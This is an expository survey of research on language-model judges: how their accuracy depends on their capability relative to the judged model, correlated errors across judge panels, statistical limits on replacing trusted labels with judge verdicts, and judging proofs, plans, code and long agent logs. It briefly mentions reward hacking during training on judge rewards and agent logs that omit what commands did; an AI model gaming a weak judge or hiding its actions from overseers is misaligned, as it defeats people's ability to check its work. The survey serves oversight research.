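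Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used GPT-4o to filter answers. On 181 fairly easy math problems, filtering reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Fairly weak models gained the most, because GPT-4o could still recognize their errors. For strong models, GPT-4o was not much more useful than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors.

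### How much the judge's own ability helps

Models that are better at solving problems are usually better at judging answers. In *Hard2Verify*, the ranking of judges roughly followed their mathematical ability. In Zhou and colleagues' study, balanced accuracy averaged over all questions rose almost linearly with the judge's own success rate, but the relationship depended on how difficult the questions were.

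On math questions of medium difficulty, the relationship between how many questions a model solves and how accurately it judges closely follows a straight line. Qwen3-32B solved about 80 percent of these questions and judged with a balanced accuracy of about 75 percent, while a model that solved about half reached 70 percent. On hard questions, judging accuracy levels off. In one hard group, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent of the questions and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent, but both judged with an accuracy of about 70 percent. The researchers suggest that neither model was good enough at these problems for the difference in solving ability to affect judging accuracy.

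Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest questions, yet their balanced accuracy as judges on those questions differed by about 10 points. Knowing the right answer evidently isn't enough to recognize another model's subtle mistake. A developer who measures the capability gap by having the judge and the judged model attempt the same questions would find almost no difference between these two judges.

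### Judges trained on older models' answers

Many developers use a small model fine-tuned on examples of good and bad verdicts as a judge, which is cheaper to run than a general model. They then keep using it as new models appear. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how well such judges evaluate answers from newer models.

One study used olympiad-style math problems with known answers and sorted nine models into two groups. The weaker, mostly older group solved about a quarter of the problems, and the stronger group solved a little under half. For each problem, the study paired a correct answer with a wrong one from the same model, so that a judge couldn't choose by recognizing a better model's style. It then trained three judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) on about 70,000 pairs from one group or the other.

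GPT-4o wrote sample verdicts with explanations, which were marked right or wrong using an answer key. Judges were then trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches them to imitate the right verdicts, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches them to favor a right verdict over a wrong one, or with both. In testing, a judge scored a point only if it picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so independent random guesses would score 25 percent.

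Write J_weak for a judge trained on the weaker group's answers, J_strong for one trained on the stronger group's, and Acc_strong and Acc_weak for accuracy on each group's answers. The study defines two measures:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when a judge trained on older models' answers judges newer models' answers. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on the newer answers by training the judge on them instead. For example, Mistral-24B trained with both methods on the weaker group's answers judged 71.4 percent of that group's pairs correctly and 65.2 percent of the stronger group's, a FutureProof of −6.2 points. Training on the stronger group's answers instead raised its accuracy on that group's pairs to 71.1 percent, a RefreshAdvantage of 5.9 points.

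FutureProof was negative in all nine settings. The table also gives the same difference for the judges before fine-tuning, calculated from the study's raw scores.

| Judge | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −4.1 | −5.5 | −3.2 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.7 | −4.0 | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-24B | −2.7 | −0.9 | −3.2 | −6.2 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on old answers generalize poorly to new ones. But the untrained judges lost almost as much as the trained ones (3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6), so outdated training data can't be the whole explanation. Stronger models' answers seem to be harder for any judge that wasn't trained on them, as Zhou and colleagues also found.

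Training judges on the stronger models' answers improved their accuracy on those answers in every setting, with a RefreshAdvantage of 0.3 to 7.6 points that was smallest with SFT. The retrained judges also stayed usable on the weaker models' answers, where their accuracy changed by −3.3 to +2.1 points. Updating an old judge worked less well than training a new one, although the update was shorter. In the study's raw scores, one further pass over the stronger models' answers raised a DPO-trained judge's accuracy on them by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, but did not raise it for Ministral-8B. All three stayed about 4 points below judges trained only on those answers.

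The later version, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026), keeps the math results and adds multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. FutureProof was also negative in all six new settings, but the losses were only 0.1 to 1.8 points. With 2,500 test pairs, the sampling error on each accuracy figure is about one point, so some of these losses could be due to chance. Retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. The size of the loss therefore seems to depend on the subject, and may be small where judging relies more on knowledge than on following a long argument.

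In Singh and colleagues' table of scores, retraining with DPO gained 7.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.3 for Ministral-8B and 4.4 for Mistral-24B. These results don't support their claim that it helps larger judges more. New questions often lowered judges' scores more than new models did. Judges scored about 5 points lower on average, and up to 10 points lower, on math questions they hadn't seen in training.

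The newest model in this study came out in March 2025. The study's main lesson for developers is probably that a judge needs regular retraining. This kind of retraining requires known correct answers for checking the new model's work, and these may not exist for problems that only the new model can solve.

### Mistakes that the judge shares

A judge that solves the question itself and compares answers can catch a wrong answer only if its own answer is different. If it makes the same mistake as the judged model, it will accept the mistake with confidence. Its accuracy therefore depends partly on how often the two models are wrong in the same way.

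Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because good models agree often just by being right. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

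Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Suppose two models each get 70 percent of four-option questions right and assign all their probability to one option on each question. By chance, both would be right on 49 percent of questions and make the same mistake on 3 percent (0.3 × 0.3, divided by the three wrong options), so c_exp is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76 percent, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would have to agree on about 91 percent of questions to have the same κ.

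Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, as measured from the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. It therefore ranked the Qwen model higher, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, at 51 percent against 41.

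Controlling for accuracy weakened the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score but did not remove it, so similar models do not seem to score well only because they are good. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were generally lower for the larger judges. Choosing a judge from another developer removes the most obvious favoritism, but judges also favored similar models from other families.

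The researchers then compared 130 models on two benchmarks, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Faulty answer keys might explain some of it, because they would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer. The evidence is also correlational, limited to multiple-choice questions, and based on models now about two years old or older.

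The trend concerns models of roughly equal ability, so it is weaker evidence about a judge much less capable than the model it judges. Such a judge may well make different mistakes from that model, but it is also more likely to overlook a coherent error. A judge close to the model in ability may be better at finding such errors, except for the ones it would have made itself.

Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges can help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct label. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). With φ at 0.39, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would count as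 only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge.

People often disagree on these questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli found a similar figure, about two independent votes, on a test of preferences between answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so mixing models does make their errors somewhat more independent.

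Some evidence suggests that the errors of recent leading models are more varied. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often rejected work for not meeting optional requirements. The low overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models err independently. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all errors made by either judge, two independent judges that are each wrong 20 percent of the time would overlap by only 11 percent.

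### Measurements on 2026 models

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) is the closest thing to a newer test of Zhou and colleagues' main result. It measures how well language-model raters could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones using the model's justifications. It compares three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four much stronger ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. The stronger models' higher accuracy did not make their answers easier to assess. Where raters did worse with the stronger models than with the small ones, the difference came mostly from the stronger models' wrong answers. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result, although even the four stronger models are no longer leading models.

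In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent judges on 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics. Experts marked each proof as valid or flawed and located the errors. The table compares the judges' verdicts with the experts' labels, in percent. The last column counts a rejection only if the judge's reasons also matched the experts' well enough.

| Judge | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
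|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20.5 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120B but was no better at rejecting flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected far more flawed proofs, partly because they were stricter, and they also rejected more than a fifth of the valid ones. Judges still differ widely in how readily they accept work, and their ability at the task predicts this poorly.

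These rates are probably lower than a judge would achieve on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept only proofs that a smaller model had found hard to judge. The table also pools proofs from several models, so it can't show whether the better provers' errors were harder to catch.

Better prompts can make a weaker judge much more accurate without improving its mathematical ability. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small open models missed flawed proofs more often than leading models, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but wrongly rejected valid ones at almost the same rate. With a set of prompts tuned for gpt-oss-120B, the smaller gpt-oss-20B found 137 of 140 errors, while Qwen3.5-35B found only 90. Small judges evidently miss some errors because their prompts don't specify where to look, though a prompt that suits one judge may not suit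 another.

Kong and colleagues improved a weak judge, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, by training it on about 2,000 proofs annotated by experts and 1,200 repaired ones. Before training, the model proved 27 percent of the undergraduate problems and rejected only 39 percent of the flawed proofs. They then accepted a proof only if the trained model judged it valid in all eight separate readings. On proofs held out from training, this system judged substantially better than GPT-5.5, a much stronger prover.

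A judge can therefore be much worse than the policy at solving problems and still be useful, as long as someone supplies trusted labels. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the labels here, and they would probably need to label more proofs as the provers improved. According to a theorem that Kohli cites, if the judge is no more capable than the policy, correcting its verdicts to measure the policy's accuracy saves at most half of the labels.

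## How many trusted labels a weaker judge can replace

Trusted labels are expensive, so a developer would like to buy a few and have a judge supply the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves the theorem that Kohli cites. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

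### Agreement and bias

Each output has a true score s, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't, and a judge score s̃, which is 1 if the judge accepts the output and 0 if it doesn't. The developer wants to know p, the share of the policy's outputs that are correct, which is the average of s. The average of s̃ is cheap to measure, but it differs from p by the judge bias:

bias = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t)

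As before, t and f are the shares of correct and incorrect outputs that the judge accepts. Wrongly accepted outputs raise the judge's average, and wrongly rejected ones lower it.

Errors that favor one model can reverse a ranking, even when the judge agrees with ground truth most of the time. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with ground truth at rate r can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 1 − r. GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85 percent of the time on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers. Suppose a judge with that agreement rate evaluates two migration agents. Agent A gets 80 percent of its migrations right, and the judge accepts 65 percent. Agent B gets 70 percent right, and the judge accepts 85 percent. The judge can agree with ground truth on 85 percent of each agent's migrations and still score the worse agent 20 points higher.

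At this level of agreement, only a true gap of more than 30 points between two models guarantees that the judge ranks them correctly. Leading models often differ by a point or two, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99 percent. These figures assume the worst case. A simulated judge that gave the right label only 60 percent of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, ranked models almost perfectly because its errors didn't favor any of them.

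### Better models with lower scores

A judge's errors can also systematically favor worse models. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 70 right, and marks another model's answer correct if it matches its own. Three better models get the same 70 right, plus some of the other 30. If one of these models gets any of those 30 wrong, its answer matches the judge's, so the judge marks it correct.

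| Model | Correct answers | Matches where the judge is right | Matches where the judge is wrong | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 5 | 75 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order of accuracy when the questions have two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is right. More questions of the same kind would only make a developer more confident in the wrong ranking. The assumption about the models has some support, since the paper cites evidence that better classifiers mostly get right what worse ones get right.

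With more than two options, wrong answers can differ, so a full reversal of the ranking is less likely. Llama-3 70B was right on 79 percent of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and using its answers to rank the ten best models on that test scrambled their order badly but did not fully reverse it.

A newer judge reversed the ranking of two models for a different reason. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had GPT-6 Sol judge customer-service conversations by two older models. On the retail tasks, a check of the final database put GPT-4o's success rate 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, while GPT-6 Sol put it 17.8 points above. Claude often called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids but the database check ignores. Part of this "error" therefore comes from different definitions of success, and a developer who cared about the rule might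 prefer the judge's.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

The usual remedy is to measure the bias and subtract it. In prediction-powered inference, the developer collects trusted labels for a small random sample, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger one. The corrected estimate is

average of s̃ on the large sample + average of (s − s̃) on the labeled sample

Suppose the judge accepts 84 percent of 100,000 test migrations. Engineers check another 1,000 and find that 80 percent are sound, but the judge accepts 85 percent of the same 1,000. The judge's acceptance rate was 5 points too high on the labeled sample, so the corrected estimate is 79 percent.

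This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is terrible, but a terrible judge makes it noisier than the labels alone. Statisticians therefore take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain average of the labels. With the best weight, the result is never noisier than the labels alone, and with unlimited judge scores it is as precise as if the developer had bought

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels. Here ρ is the correlation between s and s̃, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information about correctness. Its square is the share of the variation in the true scores that the judge's scores account for. Extra verdicts remove the uncertainty in that share, but only labels can reduce the rest.

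When the judge's scores correlate with the trusted labels at ρ = 0.6, 1,000 labels plus a very large number of judge scores give an estimate as precise as about 1,560 labels alone. Ten judge-only scores per label already raise this to about 1,490, so a million more scores add the equivalent of only about 70 labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can get more out of the same kind of data.

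### Why the saving stops at two

Suppose a policy gets 90 of 100 migrations right. A judge that is no more accurate than the policy makes at least 10 mistakes on them. A judge that makes exactly 10 is most useful if it catches all 10 bad migrations and wrongly rejects 10 good ones. It then accepts 80 migrations, all of them good, and rejects 20, half of them good.

Every migration this judge accepts is correct, and half of those it rejects are too. Before the verdict, the variance of a migration's true score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After it, the average variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, because only the rejected fifth remains uncertain. The verdict therefore removes 0.04 of the original 0.09, so ρ² is about 0.44, and each trusted label used with the judge replaces 1.8 labels used without it. In general, the best possible judge that makes as many errors as the policy multiplies the effective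 number of labels by 2p. As the policy approaches perfection, this multiplier approaches 2 and ρ² approaches one half.

Real judges' errors are rarely this helpful. Suppose the policy is right 80 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 90 percent of its correct outputs but rejects only 40 percent of its wrong ones. The judge's agreement is also 80 percent, but the factor is only 1.12. The judge in the table above does even worse because it accepts every wrong answer. Its factor is at most 1.03 for those three models, and Dorner and colleagues show that it can't exceed 1.125 for any strictly better model on yes-or-no questions.

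A judge can be unbiased and still replace no trusted labels. If the policy is right 90 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of outputs at random, the judge's acceptance rate equals the policy's accuracy, and its verdicts agree with the trusted labels 82 percent of the time. But the developer needs trusted labels to find out that the acceptance rate is correct, and might as well use them to measure the policy directly.

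The 2026 guide *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises researchers to look for a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4, which it equates with about 1.5 times the effective sample size. A judge no more accurate than the policy can exceed that target only slightly.

### Judges that check better than they solve

The theorem requires the judge's agreement with ground truth to be at least 50 percent and at most p. It also assumes that the developer samples tasks at random, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the method treats the judge as a black box, without modeling which tasks the judge handles badly.

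The condition compares the judge's verdicts with the policy's answers, so the judge's ability to solve the task matters only indirectly. When the judge grades yes-or-no questions by answering them itself, its agreement equals its accuracy. On other tasks, a judge may be much better at checking answers than at producing them. If gpt-oss-120B judged GPT-5.5's proofs as accurately as it judged the proofs in AdvancedMathBench, it would agree with the experts on about 75 percent of them, although it proved only about a third as many problems itself. GPT-5.5 proved 64.5 percent of the undergraduate problems, so the theorem's limit wouldn't apply. The factor would still be only about 1.23, because the judge misses most of the flawed proofs.

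A judge can save many labels only if it makes far fewer mistakes than the policy. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the policy, where ε is at most 1, can multiply the effective number of trusted labels by at most 2/ε. A judge with a tenth of the policy's errors could therefore multiply it by at most 20. Suppose a judge that can recompute checksums is right about 99 percent of sound migrations and 99 percent of unsound ones. It multiplies the labels by about 9.7 for a policy that gets 90 percent right, but by only about 1.96 for one that gets 99 percent right. The judge still catches the same share of errors, but failures are now so rare that half of its rejections are false alarms. To keep saving as many labels, a judge therefore has to get better at checking as the policy improves, unless its checks are already close to perfect.

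Letting the judge report a probability helps somewhat, because a plain "accept" doesn't show whether the judge was 55 or 99 percent sure. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit of two for such scores, using a suitably adjusted measure of agreement, but only for prediction-powered inference and not for every unbiased method. When Llama-3.1-405B reported probabilities on MMLU, the savings rose for every model it judged. They stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4, which was slightly weaker, but slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, which was about 5 percent less accurate.

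### Measured savings

In the main MMLU experiment, the researchers replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers and calculated the best possible factor from the measured correlation. The factor was often far below two and exceeded it only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3 70B. The judge never read the other model's reasoning, so the experiment can't show any advantage from checking that reasoning.

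MT-Bench compares two written answers to the same request, which gives the judge more of a chance to use one. Dorner and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with the experts' majority votes for six models. The factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects than the model it is judging. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, the factor by which it reduced the number of trusted labels needed was always below two.

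These models are all old, but Li got similar results with 2026 judges. Li compared 35 coding agents on 250 software issues, using automated test results as the trusted labels. On average, adding the judges was equivalent to having 1.13 times as many trusted labels. The factor was 1.64 for web agents, 1.30 for airline customer service and 1.16 for retail customer service.

In comparisons between two versions of an agent, the judge saves even fewer labels, with factors between 1.04 and 1.30. Two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the few tasks where they differ help show which is better. With 80 labeled coding tasks, adding the judge narrowed the confidence interval for the difference between two versions from 14.9 to 14.2 points. Averaging three judges' verdicts raised the factor for coding comparisons only from 1.08 to 1.15, probably because the judges share many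 errors.

### Assuming the judge's error rates

Much of the cost comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates. A developer who already knew t and f could solve for p directly:

p = (share accepted − f) / (t − f)

Reusing rates measured on the previous model can bias the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any mismatch between the models is divided by t − f, which magnifies it. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of correct outputs from either model, but 60 percent of the old model's wrong outputs and 66 percent of the new model's, which are slightly more convincing. If the new model is right half the time, the judge accepts 78 percent of its outputs, and the formula with the old rates gives 60 percent correct instead of 50.

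In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Mistral Large as judge had a t − f of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Reusing the judge's error rates from one model to the other in this subject could therefore lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. Li found that reusing error rates made 59 of 60 comparisons between agent versions less accurate than the judge's raw scores, and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

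A more cautious approach assumes only that the judge's error rates lie within certain limits. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the policy's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges calculated from the labeled sample. This method accepts a little bias in exchange for less noise, so the theorem about unbiased methods doesn't apply to it. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference, which is equivalent to having roughly 10 percent more labels. A version that also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30 percent. The judges in the main tests were much larger than the models they judged, such as Llama-3.3-70B judging Alpaca-7B, so the results provide little evidence about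 weaker judges.

Shen and colleagues also calculate how much it would help to know the judge's error rates exactly. Each label would then count as 1 + kρ² labels, where k is the number of judge-only scores per label. At ρ = 0.6 with ten scores per label, the factor is 4.6 instead of 1.49, and it keeps growing with more scores. The limit of two therefore applies only when the developer has to learn the judge's errors from the same labels.

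But no one knows these rates exactly, and a wrong assumption about them causes a bias that more verdicts from the judge won't remove. Suppose 5 percent of migrations fail, and the judge catches 80 percent of the failures and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the sound migrations. A developer who assumes that it wrongly rejects only 8 percent will estimate a failure rate of about 7.6 percent. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between knowing the rates and estimating them the "Oracle Gap". In its simulations of safety certification with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, none of the practical methods matched a test given the true rates.

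### Training on the same verdicts

The theorem is about measuring a policy's average score, but training uses verdicts differently. If a judge overrates every output by the same amount, its average is too high, but training can still work because the algorithm compares outputs and the excess cancels. A judge that accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 60 percent of wrong ones replaces few labels, yet it still rewards correct outputs more often. With enough samples, training on that signal might improve a policy, at least until reward hacking begins.

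A good measurement does not make the rewards safe either. In the migration example, the corrected estimate is that 79 percent of migrations are sound, but it does not identify which of the accepted ones are unsound, so training would still reward those.

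## Judging plans, code and agent actions

Most of the judges described so far read an answer or a proof a few pages long, but agents now do much longer tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

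Suppose the database migration would take an engineer 27 hours. The judge has to reconstruct what the agent did from a log of perhaps 2,000 steps, including changes the agent made and later undid. If it misreads 1 percent of the steps, it misreads 20, and its verdict is reliable only if none of those 20 mattered. It also has to compare the log with the actual databases, because a log can leave out what a command did. And it has to infer effects nobody has observed yet, such as what happens to an order that arrives just as the shop switches to the new database.

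### Plans with no answer key

A judge can't run a business plan or inspect its results before it is carried out, so the usual ground truth is expert opinion. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. For a staffing decision in Germany, one item might be to recommend consulting the works council.

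Six models answered the questions, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model wrote it. The experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked which checklist items it met, and ranked the answers. The grading took about five hours per question and more than 4,000 hours in total. An answer counted as solving the task if its scores averaged at least 3 and it met at least 60 percent of the checklist. Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3 percent, and the other four solved between 18 and 34 percent.

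Experts also wrote answers to 33 of the questions, and 92.4 percent of these passed. The comparison probably favors the experts, because they had also written the checklists and had revised each draft question until a small model met no more than 60 percent of its checklist. The gap between experts and models may well be real, but its size depends on these choices.

Arnal and colleagues then had a language-model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade all the answers in the same way. The table compares its average scores with the experts'.

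| Model | Quality, experts | Quality, judge | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the six models exactly as the experts did. But it overrated the quality of the three best models' answers and underrated the rest, so its scores spanned 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the experts' scores. It was also stricter than the experts about the checklist for every model. A developer could use this judge to choose between these models, but not to decide whether a plan meets a fixed standard.

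The judge also agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Ignoring ties, the judge and an expert put nearly three quarters of pairs of answers in the same order, compared with about two thirds for two experts. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artifact of the judge's more extreme scores, but that explanation seems incomplete, because spreading scores further apart doesn't change their order. The judge may be more consistent than a single expert.

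The study tested only one judge, which was not one of the six models that answered the questions, so the results can't show how accuracy changes with the capability gap. The judge also had the experts' checklists. Wentworth worried that customers who outsource work don't know which flaws to look for, but the checklists gave the judge that information. A shop owner who asks a model to review the plan to close the warehouse would have no such list. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' grades are forecasts of how well the plans would work.

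### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Developers can run code, so they often use automated tests to judge it. A good report of the work can't change the test results, but the tests cover only what someone thought to check. METR has twice compared whether code passes the tests with whether it is good enough to merge (add to a project's code).

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none fit to merge without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do the main job correctly. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about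 a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task.

This sample was small, and METR's own staff reviewed it. For a larger study, METR (2026) hired four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests agents on real software problems. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five models without knowing whether a model or a person had written them.

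Maintainers can be inconsistent too. When they reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower than on the automated tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

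Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for more basic faults, such as breaking other code or not solving the problem. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

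The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well over a year old, and current models may do better. The agents also had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suspects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. But passing tests was a poor substitute for a maintainer's verdict, even ignoring how hard the code would be to maintain.

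Tests can also reject good work. In a discussion of flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found acceptable work for only one.

### Automated code review

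A language-model judge can check a code change for faults that no test covers. OpenAI trained such a reviewer as part of its coding models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked in practice and measures its precision (the share of its comments that were correct) and its recall (the share of real faults it found).

Earlier reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps some code around them. This is fast, but a changed line may be wrong only because of how another file uses it. Given just the changes, GPT-5 found many serious faults but also raised many false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues let it search the whole project and run code, it found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further. In contrast, telling it to be more or less cautious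 mostly traded missed faults against false alarms.

The reviewer is meant to comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a real fault later would take an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm loses trust worth another 10 minutes. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, it is worth posting when 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) is positive, or when p is above about 21 percent. A comment that would save only 2 minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes 5.

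OpenAI accepted lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. For training rewards, Trębacz and colleagues recommend a separate judge that catches as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. It commented on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46 percent of these comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written changes. This suggests that many of the comments were useful, but developers sometimes follow bad advice, and the figures leave out faults that nobody found.

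In a controlled test on known faults, the reviewer found many of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But it found fewer faults in model-written code than in human-written code, and its recall on model-written code also fell more sharply when it had less computation. The test supports the idea that checking code takes less computation than writing it, but doesn't show whether this holds when the reviewer is less capable than the writer, because the same underlying model did both. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a team might treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

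### Seeing a fault and praising it

A judge can misjudge code even when the faulty line is in the text it is given. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running judges in commercial software, including one that scored code from 1 to 5. One program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive.

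Wahi argues that the judge didn't overlook the discarded errors, because it described the code accurately before approving it. The judge may instead have failed to predict that an operator would never learn of a failure, or it may have predicted this and scored it above a crash. Asking the judge what happens when a customer's file fails to load would help distinguish these explanations. Showing it the same code again wouldn't help in either case.

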